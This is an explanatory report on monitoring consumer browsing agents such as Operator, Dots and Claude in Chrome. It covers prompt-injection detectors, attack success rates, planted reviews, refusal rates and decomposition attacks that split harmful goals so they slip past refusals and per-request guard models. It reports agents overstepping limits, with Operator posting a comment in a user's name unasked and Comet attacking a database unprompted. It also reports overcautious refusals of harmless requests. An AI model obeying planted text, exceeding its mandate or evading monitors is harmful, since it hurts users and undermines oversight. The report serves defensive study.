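# Monitoring consumer AI agents for attacks and misuse

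## Consumer AI agents and the three sources of harm

A consumer AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on the internet for an ordinary person, such as buying a product, answering email or filling in a form. Many are browsing agents, which operate a web browser much as a person would, reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. Strangers plant text on web pages to take agents over, and some users want an agent to do harm. Providers, the companies that run the agents, therefore have to watch them using monitors, which are separate systems that read an agent's inputs or actions and flag suspected attacks or misuse.

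### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent works in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the model behind the company's first browsing agent, Operator, divides this loop into perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot, reasons in text about what to do next given the earlier screenshots and actions, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It then receives a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

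The model acts through a surrounding program, the harness, which sends it the task, runs the actions it returns and sends back screenshots. In the preview version of OpenAI's developer tool, the model returned one action at a time. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the newer version returns a batch, so several clicks can occur between screenshots, and the model can also write short scripts that control the browser directly. A task's trace is the ordered record of the user's messages, the pages or tool results, and the agent's replies and actions. Monitors work from all or part of this trace.

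Most steps in a trace change nothing outside the browser. One example, from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), is buying a pair of shoes. The agent searches, opens a few shops and filters by size. It puts a pair in the basket, which the user can undo with a click. At the checkout it types in a name, an address and perhaps a card number. OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, and to treat opening a link the same way if the web address contains such data. Then the agent presses the order button, which makes the payment. In a task of some dozens of steps, most of the consequences come from filling in the form and placing the order.

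### From Operator to always-on agents

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. It was clumsy by later standards. The underlying model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use on which people complete 72.4%. OpenAI also expected the user to stay close by. On email sites and other sensitive pages, a feature called watch mode paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator declined banking transactions.

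OpenAI released Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes how it combined Operator's browser with deep research, a tool that gathers sources and writes reports, and added a terminal for running code and connections to apps such as Gmail. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month, and Plus and Team subscribers got 40. Users could schedule a finished task to repeat, an early step towards agents that run unattended. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and wider audience made ChatGPT agent riskier overall than Operator.

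Other companies put the agent into the user's own browser. Anthropic made a Chrome extension, Google built its Gemini model into Chrome, and Perplexity made a complete browser called Comet. Operator had worked in a remote browser, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* notes, and users had to log in there. An agent in the user's own browser can use the accounts the user is already logged in to.

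The consumer agents of late 2026 act without waiting for a request. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat.

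Both products spread quickly. Dots at first required a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, or one of the larger business plans. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and switched them on by default for Enterprise accounts (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Muse arrived in the UK on November 24, on phones, the web and WhatsApp (Levytam, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*, 2026). Meta announced its EU launch on December 7 (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026).

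In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot works while its user is away. It finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The task was triggered by something the agent read rather than by a request that day, and the user may first hear of it when only the approval is missing. Watch mode is little use here because nobody is at the screen to notice a strange click. Monitoring is also harder, because a standing assignment may give the monitor only a broad aim from weeks ago to compare actions with, whereas in the shoe purchase it has a request the user typed minutes earlier.

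Always-on agents also have more access to the user's accounts. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. An email address gives strangers another way to send the agent text. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, but a user who answers a phone notification has seen much less of the task than one who watched it happen.

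### Harmful users, harmful websites and mistaken models

OpenAI's Operator system card groups the risks by source. The user may ask for something harmful, the website may be hostile, or the model may make a harmful mistake.

A harmful user directs the agent to commit fraud, for example, or to buy illicit goods. OpenAI's rules for Operator also forbade using it to impersonate people without their consent, harass them or invade their privacy. Training prevents much of this misuse before any monitor is involved. On an internal test set, Operator refused 97% of tasks involving illicit activity, including an order for regulated chemicals to a home address. OpenAI cautioned that even a perfect score on such a test would not guarantee the same result in real use.

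A harmful website attacks through prompt injection, which is text in a page, email or file that the agent mistakes for the user's instruction and follows. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to check the inbox, which contains a message posing as the user's request to fill in a survey. Operator asked before opening the link. OpenAI tested the finished model on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions at some point, which makes the test a harsh one. The attack still worked in 23% of them, compared with 62% with no mitigations. OpenAI's staff reviewed the results by hand and found only one truly concerning case. Still, the model did not resist every attack, which is the reason for having a monitor behind it.

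Agents can also cause harm simply by making mistakes. OpenAI tested the model without its safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected users to request, and 13 ended in an error that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of these within minutes. The other five were worse: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. Models have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered Dots at launch, produced unintended outcomes, such as exposing confidential information or deleting data, 89% less often than its GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of difficult business scenarios. This figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often Astra still goes wrong.

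The categories overlap, because a hostile page can cause harm only if the model mistakenly obeys it. OpenAI classifies prompt injection as a model mistake in parts of the system card. In a trace, an email to the wrong address looks the same whether the model made its own error or followed planted text, so a reviewer can distinguish the two only by checking what the agent read beforehand.

Monitoring for attacks and misuse deals mainly with harmful websites and harmful users, which require different checks and different remedies. A hijacked agent departs from what its user asked for, so a monitor can compare the agent's actions with the request. When the user is the source of harm, the actions may match the request exactly, so the monitor has to compare the request with the provider's rules and any other information it has about the account. Pausing the task and warning the user helps the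 victim of a prompt injection, but does little to stop a user who intended the harm.

### What a monitor consists of

Four choices define a monitor: what it reads, how often it runs, how it scores a case, and the threshold, which is the score above which it raises a flag. It may read the current screen alone, the user's messages, the agent's proposed action, the whole trace, or months of an account's history. It may run at every screen, only before certain actions, or once the task is over. For scoring, a list of banned sites gives a yes or no. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, typically gives a number for how suspicious the case is. A general language model can read the material alongside a written policy and give reasons for its assessment. For example, Operator's prompt-injection monitor read the screen while the agent worked and paused the agent when it raised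 a flag. OpenAI had tuned it to miss as little as possible.

Each choice limits what the others can achieve. A monitor that has access only to the screen may detect planted text, but it cannot detect that the user asked for something harmful. A monitor that runs on the complete trace has far more information, but it can give a verdict only after the agent has finished.

Three numbers describe how well a monitor performs. To define them, suppose a provider handles 10,020 shopping tasks in a day. In 20 of them the agent encounters a page with planted instructions, and the other 10,000 are harmless. The monitor flags 18 of the 20 attacks and 100 of the harmless tasks.

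- Recall is the share of real attacks or misuse that the monitor flags: 18 out of 20, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 18 out of 118, or about 15%.

So a monitor that catches nine attacks in ten and disturbs only one harmless task in a hundred is still wrong in most of its alarms. The cause is the rarity of attacks. If *p* is the share of cases that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

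precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the same 10,000 harmless tasks were mixed with 2,000 attacks, the same monitor would flag 1,800 attacks and 100 harmless tasks, for a precision of about 95%. A provider therefore learns little about live traffic from a precision figure measured on a test set full of attacks, unless someone recalculates it for the real attack rate.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the provider lowered it enough to catch all 20 attacks, and the monitor then also flagged 500 harmless tasks, precision would fall below 4%.

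The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per screen or per task. A monitor that checks every screen can make many errors in a single task. If its false-positive rate is 1% per screen and errors on different screens are independent, a harmless task of 50 screens has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^50).

### Three moments for monitoring

A provider can place a monitor at three points in the loop, and OpenAI used all of them for Operator. When the agent reads a page, a monitor can examine it before the agent acts. In the shoe purchase, this happens when a product page with planted text loads. Operator had an additional model that paused the agent when it detected suspicious content on the screen. Automated checkers also reviewed users' interactions in real time and could warn or block users.

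The next opportunity is a pre-action check, a review or user confirmation that an action must pass before it takes effect. For example, OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before submitting an order or sending an email. Such checks can be limited to the few steps with consequences, so that searching and scrolling continue without interruption.

After-the-fact monitoring, also called post-hoc monitoring, covers what the agent has already done. OpenAI combined automated detection with human review to find prohibited uses of Operator, with child safety and deceptive activity among the priorities. A reviewer at this stage can read the whole trace and compare it with others, but it is too late to stop a shop that has already taken the user's money and address. The findings can still protect other people, because OpenAI's staff could add a newly identified suspicious pattern to the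 live monitor within hours.

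## Detecting web pages that try to hijack the agent

### From planted text to unwanted action

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains the attack with the example of an agent asked to answer a user's overnight emails. One of the emails comes from an attacker, who has worded it so that the model will find the user's bank statements and pass them on. The model receives the user's request and the text of all the emails as input, and nothing in that input reliably marks which parts it should obey. If the model mistakes the attacker's text for part of its task, it searches the mailbox for statements, attaches them to a reply and sends it. The user gave the agent access to the mailbox, so these steps are all within its permissions, and the email service would not normally block them.

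*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) divides such an attack into four stages: injection, when the attacker plants the text; perception, when the agent collects it with the rest of the page; interpretation, when the model treats it as an instruction; and execution, when the agent carries it out. A monitor that reads pages has to intervene between perception and execution.

When the attacker's email appeared on Operator's screen, the monitor classified the screen as a suspected injection or as harmless. If the monitor flagged it, the task paused and the user saw a warning, then could look at the email and decide whether to continue. The monitor did not predict whether the agent would obey the text on the screen, so some correct flags were for attacks the agent would have ignored.

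How an agent perceives a page determines what a monitor has to read. Operator worked from screenshots, but other agents read the page's underlying code, which can contain text that the browser never displays. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses by Khodayari and colleagues, which found working injections on about 11,700 pages. Around 70% of the injections were in parts of the code that only a machine reads. A monitor that checks only the screen would miss those, and a user who checks the page after a warning may see nothing wrong.

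The crawl also suggests that roughly one address in 100,000 contains an attack. People don't visit addresses at random, and attackers prefer busy pages, so an agent's real exposure could be quite different. Still, nearly all the pages a monitor reads will be harmless.

### Operator's monitor

OpenAI published the first figures for a monitor of this kind in January 2025, for Operator. The monitor flagged 76 of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, for a recall of 99%. Its precision was 90%. The attempt it missed was a borderline case that did not succeed against Operator. The monitor also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from Operator's normal work, a false-positive rate of about 0.3%.

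The 90% precision and the 46 false alarms must come from different sets of cases, because 76 correct flags and 46 false alarms together would give a precision of 62%. The 90% was measured on a test set where attacks were common, so precision on live traffic would be much lower.

The monitor missed one of 77 attacks, so its true recall on similar attacks could plausibly be as low as 93%. A larger uncertainty is whether future attacks will resemble those tested. During one red-teaming session, testers found new attacks that brought recall down to 79%, and OpenAI raised it to 99% within a day by updating the monitor. For a technique that nobody at the company has seen before, 79% is probably the better estimate, though even that may be too high.

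A day is still fast compared with retraining the agent's own model to resist a new attack. A provider can update a separate monitor without retraining that model, and in its later account OpenAI gives this as the reason for running monitors alongside safety training. It adds that the monitors can also catch people who use its platform to develop injections, before they try them on anyone.

Operator still obeyed planted text in 23% of scenarios in a separate test, which ran the model without the monitor. Changing only the prompt had left the rate in that test at 47%. Multiplying the 23% by the monitor's 1% miss rate gives about one attack in 400, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many get through. The two tests used different attacks, and wording that fools the agent may be more likely than average to fool the monitor too. The one direct piece of evidence on how the two worked together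 is that the monitor caught the one remaining case that OpenAI's reviewers had found truly concerning.

### BrowseSafe

OpenAI published the results of Operator's monitor but very little about how it was built. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has been more open. Researchers from Purdue University and Perplexity describe a detector in detail in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) and release both the model and the data.

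They began with the test data, because they thought existing tests were too easy. Most consisted of single-line injections, with few harmless pages that could confuse a detector. Real web pages are full of instructions to the reader, such as "subscribe", "click" or "call now". A detector that has learned to react to commanding language may do well on a simple test but raise many false alarms on an ordinary shopping site.

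To make the test realistic, the researchers studied 100,000 anonymised results that a browser agent with millions of users had received from its tools, such as the contents of pages it had opened. They used these to work out what typical pages look like, then built 14,719 samples in four steps. First, they took text from real websites and removed identifying details. Second, they wrapped the text in page code, using eight layout styles. Third, they added distractors, which are harmless elements that resemble an attack or its hiding place. Finally, they planted attacks in some of the pages, either by hiding them in the code or by having a language model rewrite a visible passage so that the attack fitted the page's subject.

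The researchers put distractors in both harmless and malicious pages. Distractors are things that legitimate sites also contain, such as developers' comments, hidden form fields that carry security tokens, and invisible text for people who use screen readers. If only the malicious pages had contained them, a detector could have scored well by flagging every page with a hidden field. Across more than 20 models, average accuracy, weighting attacks and harmless pages equally, was about 90% on pages with no distractors and about 81% on pages with three. The 90% figure is based on only 44 pages, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Accuracy stayed near 80% on pages with more than three distractors.

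The detector is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model that is quick for its size because it uses only about a tenth of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples, in this case one pass through 11,039 of the samples. Early versions, trained without difficult harmless examples, memorised words that are common in attacks and performed poorly on realistic attacks.

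In the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, developers mark every tool that can bring in outside content, such as web pages, emails, calendar entries or uploaded files. The detector checks what these tools return while the agent's model plans its next step, which hides much of the delay. It reads the raw content, not an AI model's summary of it, because the attack may already have influenced the summary. The system splits long pages into chunks, checks them in parallel, and flags the whole page if any chunk is flagged.

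An agent can continue its task after a page is flagged, whereas with Operator a flag stopped the task. The system replaces the page's content with a notice explaining what happened, so that the agent can change course and tell the user. The notice leaves out the details of the attack, because an agent that repeats them to the user might end up following them. This lets a provider set a more sensitive threshold, since losing one page is less disruptive than a pause that needs the user's attention every time. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, and suggest that systems with efficient interventions could accept 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks.

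On the 3,680 test pages, BrowseSafe reached a recall of 84.1% and a precision of 97.8%. It missed about 290 of 1,835 attacks and flagged about 35 of 1,845 harmless pages. The false-positive rate of nearly 2% is somewhat above the stated target. It is also several times the rate for Operator's monitor, but the harmless pages here were designed to be difficult, while Operator's came from normal use.

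BrowseSafe was also fast, typically needing less than a second per page. Among the general-purpose models in the comparison, all from 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 came closest to BrowseSafe in accuracy, with a recall of about 80% and a precision of about 93%, but it took 23 to 36 seconds. A complex task can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and waiting that long at each one would make the agent too slow to use. OpenAI's GPT-5 was almost as accurate as Sonnet and answered in about two seconds. The smaller Haiku 4.5 caught more attacks than BrowseSafe, up to 87%, but about a quarter of its flags were wrong. PromptGuard-2, a family of very small classifiers, answered in a fifth of a second on an ordinary processor but found at most 22% of the attacks.

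BrowseSafe's lead over the general models comes largely from its training data, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same fine-tuning. To see how well the detector handles unfamiliar material, they retrained it several times, each time leaving out one category of material and then testing on it. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high. The normal version scored 0.905. The retrained versions scored 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack (the same as the best general-purpose model), and 0.788 on attacks in kinds of places that the training had not covered.

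The specialised detector is therefore ahead only when attacks resemble those in its training data. The researchers propose sending borderline cases to a slower reasoning model and using its findings to improve the detector. This should help when the detector is unsure, but an attack that it confidently classifies as harmless would never reach the second model. BrowseSafe also reads only text, so it can't detect instructions inside an image.

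### Attack rates for current agents

Some of the providers' published attack rates are for the model alone, and others are for the model with its monitors running. The main figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's browsing agents follow.

| Agent or model | What the test included | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | Model alone | 23% of 31 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Model alone | 17.6% |
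| Claude Opus 4.5 | Model and page-reading monitor | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Model alone | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Model, page-reading monitor and action classifier | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Model, page-reading monitor and action classifier | 0.3% |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published with the full release of the company's browser extension in 2026. They are all from one test that used attacks from professional red-teamers, while Operator's figure comes from a different, much smaller test. The rates for the models alone count only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes never opens the malicious page.

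Anthropic monitors what Claude reads with detectors it calls probes, which scan everything Claude's tools return. When a probe finds a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user before acting. This response is milder than Operator's pause, and it leaves the final judgment to the model under attack. The action classifier instead compares what Claude is about to do with what the user asked for.

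For Opus 4.5, the probes available in November 2025 barely lowered the rate on this test, from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic has since extended them to more types of attack. The largest measured improvement, from 17.6% to 3.8%, came from the model itself. The complete system lowered the rate further, from 3.8% to zero, but Anthropic's 2026 figures for it combine the probes with the action classifier, so they don't show how much of that drop came from the probes.

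The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards, and 8.0% for the model alone. That test used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. When red-teamers' attacks were used instead, the success rate against the same model with probes was more than ten times as high. Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning setting and the grading method, so harder attacks do not explain the whole difference. It has now retired the older test, on which no attack succeeds against its newer models even without the monitors.

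The risk also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker who plants text on a popular page gets a new attempt with every agent that visits, and can revise the text between visits. Newer models are much more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with its safeguards across 129 browser scenarios, though that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Anthropic's own figures predate Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in November.

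OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* mentions several automated monitors that identify and block attacks, but gives no rates for them. In November 2025, the company said that attackers had not yet adopted prompt injection significantly. A month later, according to The Decoder, it conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

Google says it defends its Chrome agent in layers, one of which detects threats in real time. A prompt-injection classifier runs in parallel with the agent, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*. Other layers limit which sites the agent may use and check its actions. Google's description does not include an attack success rate for the model alone or for the whole system, so outsiders cannot compare the agent's defences with Claude's.

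### Attacks that page-reading misses

Untrusted text can mislead a monitor that reads it. Some attacks also leave little on the page for even a good monitor to detect.

Some injections look like help with the user's task. Shapira and colleagues call these task-aligned. The planted text is written as a notice or a suggestion that would improve the result, rather than as an order to abandon the agent's instructions, and the agent follows it as a sensible way to finish the job. To test these injections, the researchers built a travel site called City-Explorer, posted comments on it as an attacker would, and gave several agents ordinary tasks such as summarising a page.

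Operator was one of these agents. In one demonstration it left City-Explorer for an unrelated news site. In another it returned a summary about New York City, which was not the page's subject. In a third, a logged-in user asked for a summary and told Operator to handle everything "end-to-end" during a coffee break. Operator posted an embarrassing comment in the user's name without asking for confirmation, and no warning about a suspected injection appeared. These demonstrations show that this type of attack could get past Operator's defences in 2025, but not how often it would have done so. Shapira and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 100% for their attacks as a whole, which they tried on several agents and underlying models.

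The researchers found it much harder to get Operator to post a comment without asking the user when the user's request didn't include the phrase "end-to-end". OpenAI similarly advises users that asking an agent to review their inbox and take "whatever action is needed" leaves more room for an attacker than a specific request. Always-on agents such as Dots are more exposed to this risk because they often work from broad standing instructions.

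A better text classifier alone seems unlikely to solve this, because websites do move and a notice that sends visitors to a newer page is usually genuine. Shapira and colleagues recommend detectors as an early layer of defence, but warn that they may fail to distinguish a malicious instruction from a real refinement of the task. A monitor that also receives the user's request and the agent's next action has more information for making that distinction.

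Malicious browser extensions can also hijack an agent. An extension is a small program that the user adds to the browser, and many have permission to read and change every page the user opens. A malicious extension, or a legitimate one that a criminal has taken over, may be able to alter what the agent reads or enter text where the user would normally type. The agent may then receive the attacker's words as a request from the user. A monitor that screens web content would miss this text because it does not come from the website or arrive as part of a page. BrowseSafe's threat model covers people who control a website and people who post on one, but not attackers who use extensions. Agents that run inside the user's own browser are the most exposed, since they share it with the user's extensions. An agent with its own remote browser, as Operator had, avoids most of this risk.

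Finally, a page can bias the agent's advice. Fake reviews that praise one business and disparage its competitors contain no instruction for a monitor to recognise, yet they may determine which business the user pays. In November 2026, Zendel and colleagues published a test of this attack on four production browser agents. They set up a page with fictitious businesses and planted reviews, and asked each agent for a recommendation 20 times. They then repeated the test with a conventional prompt injection. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent chose the attacker's listing.

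| Browser agent | Planted reviews | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

These results are for complete products, including any monitors the companies had running. Comet and the Codex browser resisted the injection every time, which fits the progress Anthropic has reported for its own agent, but both were sometimes swayed by the reviews. The numbers are rough because all the trials used one page, and zero successes in 20 trials would not be surprising even if the true success rate were 10%. The agents also only made recommendations, so the test doesn't show whether any of them would have booked or paid.

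Zendel and colleagues also ran the planted texts through two detectors that companies use to screen content for injections. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 46% of the conventional injections and none of the biased reviews. Lakera Guard flagged 84% of the injections and 22% of the reviews, but it also flagged 8% of genuine reviews, so part of that 22% may just reflect its usual false-alarm rate.

The text of a review doesn't show whether the writer was ever a customer. Review sites had this problem long before agents existed, and they came to rely on evidence outside the text, such as when reviews appear and which accounts post together. A monitor that reads one page at a time has none of that information. Zendel and colleagues instead instructed three models to look for independent support before letting a serious accusation rule out a business, and the attack's success rate fell from 68.4%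 to 3.6%. They tested this only against an attacker who didn't adapt to the new rule. The rule also makes the agent wait for confirmation before acting on a true warning from a single customer.

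## Detecting harmful requests within a single task

When the user intends harm, there may be no planted text for a monitor to find, so it has to check the request itself, or a series of requests, against the provider's rules.

### Forbidden uses and the signs they leave

OpenAI forbade Operator users to commit fraud, impersonate others, make illicit purchases or invade people's privacy. It also forbade them to send spam, mislead people about the extent to which they were dealing with an agent, or break the law by automating stock trading or similar decisions. OpenAI also did not want ChatGPT agent to gamble, make transfers between financial accounts, or research personal details that people expect to stay private.

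Each kind of misuse can leave signs in the trace. The request is the most direct evidence, but the sites the agent opens, the data it types and the order of its steps can matter just as much. The table lists some typical signs, each with an innocent task that would look much the same.

| Forbidden use | Possible signs in the trace | Innocent task with similar signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Several payment cards tried in a row at one checkout | A customer's first two cards are declined |
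| Spam | Near-identical messages to a long list of people | A club secretary writes to all the members |
| Impersonation | Messages or forms in a name other than the user's | An assistant handles a manager's correspondence |
| Illicit purchase | A search for a regulated product, then an order to a home address | A patient orders a prescribed medicine |
| Collecting private data | Searches that combine one person's name with an address, employer and relatives | A solicitor traces a missing heir |

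A harmful request and a legitimate one can leave identical traces. Suppose two users each ask an agent to reset the password of someone else's email account. One is helping her father, who is locked out and is reading her the security code from his phone. The other has picked up his former partner's phone while she is out of the room. Both agents open the same recovery page, enter the other person's address and the code, and choose a new password. The two cases differ only in whether the account's owner agreed, and nothing in the browser shows that.

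Later steps may distinguish the two cases. The daughter will probably stop once her father can log in, whereas the former partner may have the agent search old messages. By then, though, he already has access. The agent could instead ask at the start whether the owner agreed, but it usually can't check the answer.

Websites also struggle to tell harmful agents from legitimate ones. hCaptcha, which sells bot detection to websites, says that legitimate agents can trigger security alerts because they behave so much like abusive ones, and that their users' accounts may be blocked as a result.

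### Refusal by the model

The agent's own refusal is the first layer of defence. Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activity in a test that put them either at the start or in the middle of a conversation. It also refused 97% of prohibited financial tasks and all searches for sensitive personal data.

This caution made Operator less useful. OpenAI's standard chat test includes harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Operator avoided refusing these 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI had tuned Operator to be especially careful for its first release.

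A better model can reduce both missed harmful requests and needless refusals. In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to its newer o3 model, which refused every harmful request in the same three tests of agent tasks (OpenAI, 2025). On a separate test, needless refusals fell from 30% to 13%. Later progress was uneven. ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks and 97% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator.

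Providers' summaries for current models mostly compare one model with another. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did at least as well as Opus 4.8 across its agent safety tests, which include malicious computer use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

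In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, independent researchers Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven models 253 harmful tasks involving workplace software such as databases, code repositories and file storage. Six of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of them. The seventh, a small open model for programming called Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 24%. The tasks are quite different from consumer browsing, but the results suggest that leading models still recognise most openly harmful assignments.

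Two weaknesses matter particularly for browsing agents. The first is accepting claims of permission that the model cannot verify. In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did this somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In the two password resets, a model would have only such a claim to go on.

The other is the graphical interface. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's finding that some misuse was absent or much rarer when the model worked only in text. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when the model worked through windows and menus. It saw similar results with the earlier Opus 4.5. A refusal rate measured in chat may therefore not hold when the same model uses a browser.

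### Blocked sites and separate classifiers

OpenAI also blocked both Operator and ChatGPT agent from opening certain websites associated with prohibited activity. Blocking sites takes few resources and doesn't depend on how the user words the request. It is useful against illicit purchases, which often require a particular kind of seller. It does little against fraud at an ordinary shop or harassment by email, because the provider can't block those sites without making the agent useless.

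The o3 version of Operator also had rate limits at several levels to deter large-scale abuse. Such limits are most useful against spam, where any single message may look harmless and the damage comes from sending thousands.

A separate classifier can catch harmful requests that the model accepts and that involve no blocked site. The provider decides how to handle requests that score high. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), queries on certain topics go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead of Fable. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Users who trigger one by mistake still get an answer, so a sensitive threshold does less harm here, as with BrowseSafe.

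With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms from its classifiers but continued to block some harmless or borderline uses as a precaution. These classifiers target high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so their trigger rate is weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect fraud or spam, where the forbidden and permitted versions of a task may contain the same words.

### hCaptcha's tests of browser agents

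hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) describes a test of how agents handle this everyday kind of abuse. In October 2025, the company's threat analysts tried 20 common scenarios on five agents. The scenarios included opening multiple accounts, trying out lists of card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. Testers also had agents reset other people's passwords, guess discount codes and try to get past paywalls. They first asked in plain English, and if the agent refused, they reworded the request and finally used very basic techniques for overcoming refusals.

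| Agent | Scenarios counted | Completed | Refusals recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| Manus AI | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 |

Together, the agents completed 81 of the 89 cases, or 91%. Most cases needed no rewording, and Claude and Manus never needed a second attempt. hCaptcha attributed most failures to missing features. Atlas, for example, could not insert the stolen login data that one scenario called for. In another scenario, it reset a password after the tester claimed to have approval. Comet attacked a website's database to extract hidden data, although nobody had asked it to use that method.

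These results are very different from OpenAI's 97%, probably largely because the tasks were different. An order for regulated chemicals is suspicious in itself, but an honest user might also want to reset a friend's password or try several discount codes, so a model has less reason to refuse. hCaptcha reported no results for harmless versions of its scenarios, so its results don't show how many honest users a stricter agent would turn away.

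hCaptcha also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells websites a product for detecting browser agents, and its report closes by promoting that product. The counts are small, and Claude Computer Use and Gemini Computer Use were tools for developers, not finished consumer products. A completed task also doesn't prove that the provider failed to notice. Monitoring could have flagged the testers' accounts afterwards, and the counts cover only what the agents did.

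The test is now more than a year old, and the models behind these agents have changed. Kothamasu and colleagues measured high refusal rates in a newer, independent test, but most of its tasks were crimes inside an organisation, such as falsifying audit records. Their results don't show whether today's consumer agents would still reset a stranger's password.

### Decomposition attacks

In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. A user planning invoice fraud might ask an agent, in separate requests, to find out who handles payments at a small company, draft a polite reminder about an unpaid bill, open a new email account, and send the reminder. Each request also has legitimate uses. The fraud becomes visible only when someone notices that the email account imitates a real supplier and that the bill doesn't exist.

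Kothamasu and colleagues designed their 253 tasks to measure this. Each task is a chain of dependent steps, which a language model split into three to nine separate requests, six on average. The agent received each request with no memory of the earlier ones, so only the files and records it had already changed connected the steps. The six models that had refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks refused at least one request in only 6% to 17% of the split ones. They completed 43% to 68% of the split tasks, compared with at most 3% of the whole ones. Most of the remaining failures were due to mistakes in operating the software, so better models could well complete more.

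Classifiers that checked one request at a time did no better. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the individual requests to three open guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled about 97% of the requests harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 requests agreed with each guard's labels at least 94% of the time. The labels were therefore mostly correct, and the evidence of harm was not in any single request.

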